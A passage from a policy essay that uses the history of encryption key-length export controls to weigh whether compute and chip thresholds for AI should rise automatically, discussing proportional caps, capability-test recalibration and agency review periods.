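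Regulators might have raised the key-length limit again, to 64 bits. The same machine would have needed up to six and a half years to find a 64-bit key, and a government could have cut this to about a week by building 300 of them. But another government could have done the same, and a criminal group might have managed it once computers were tens of times faster. Nobody could search all the keys at 128 bits. In the Stanford framework's terms, there was no usable range, because any key short enough for American intelligence agencies to break would soon be too short to protect a bank. Foreign companies also offered strong encryption, and any programmer could write it from published descriptions.

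In January 2000 the United States allowed companies to export encryption of any key length to private buyers in most of the world after a single technical review. It kept its embargo on seven countries that it accused of supporting terrorism, and stricter rules for some sales to foreign governments. The 56-bit threshold is still on the control list, but practically every modern product exceeds it, and most ship under exceptions. How a product is controlled now depends mainly on its type, the buyer and the destination.

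### Whether a threshold should rise by itself

American intelligence agencies had as much reason to read foreign messages in 2000 as in 1992, but the government relaxed the rule because it could no longer enforce it usefully. The main objection to automatic updating is that raising a threshold on a schedule, or with the market, relaxes the control whether or not the danger has fallen. For example, a weapons simulation that needs 10,000 MTOPS still needs only that much after desktop computers improve.

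Raising a threshold gives up no protection when it follows what the restricted country can already get, as with the exemption for models no larger than the best open-weight one, because the control has already stopped working. This reasoning does not hold when the threshold follows the best American product. Moolenaar objected to selling China the fourth-best American chip because such a limit would rise with each new Nvidia generation even if Huawei made no progress.

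Another reply is that some dangers depend only on the size of the American lead, as supporters of a trailing line for chips assume. Moolenaar partly accepts this, since his letter also proposes capping China's total computing power at 10 percent of America's. If the American total quadrupled, so would China's allowance. A proportional cap is reasonable for military competition, but it protects poorly against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the compute needed to train such a model doesn't increase as America builds more data centers.

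*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for limits on AI training, suggests using capability tests to recalibrate a compute threshold. This comes closest to meeting the objection, because the threshold would change only when the evidence about danger changed, and it could go down. If a model trained with 10²⁵ operations passed a test that had previously required 10²⁶, officials would lower the threshold. They would then have to regulate more developers, and they would depend on tests that keep becoming too easy for the best models.

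A legislature could also let the threshold rise automatically but give security agencies time to object. The waiting period in the 1998 act served a similar purpose, but the administration waited it out and submitted reports that omitted most of the required analysis. A stricter version would block the increase until an agency had published its findings, though this would restore some of the delay that automatic updating was meant to remove.

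For training compute, the objection also applies to leaving the threshold unchanged, because a fixed threshold allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient.
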